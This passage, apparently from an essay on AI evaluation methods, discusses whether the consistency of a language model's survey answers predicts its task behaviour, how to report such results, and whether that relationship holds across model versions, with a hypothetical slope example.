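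The evaluator should therefore report a separate result for each outcome, with its margin of error. She could combine the results if consistency predicts both outcomes, and if the issues where behaviour follows the answers most closely are also those where the answers are hardest to change. Cronbach and Meehl similarly recommend stating how far a test measures the construct rather than declaring that it "is valid".

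### Does the result carry over to the next version?

Developers replace models every few months, and Alexander and Kling treat stability across versions as a new kind of reliability that human surveys never needed. The two newest models in their study were available only under names without dates, so anyone repeating the study could get a different model without knowing it. Evaluators should use dated versions, or open models that they can store.

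The relationship between consistency and the outcomes has to carry over to a new version, even if the attitudes change. If the new version opposes euthanasia where the old one supported it, she could still use consistency to tell which of its answers guide its work. To test this, she can use the equation from the old version to predict the new version's behaviour on a hundred or so issues, then run the tasks. If the old slopes were 0.50 on consistent issues and 0.10 on inconsistent ones, and the new version's are both about 0.30, she can no longer use consistency to decide which answers to rely on. That could easily happen if the developer began training for consistency after the old version.
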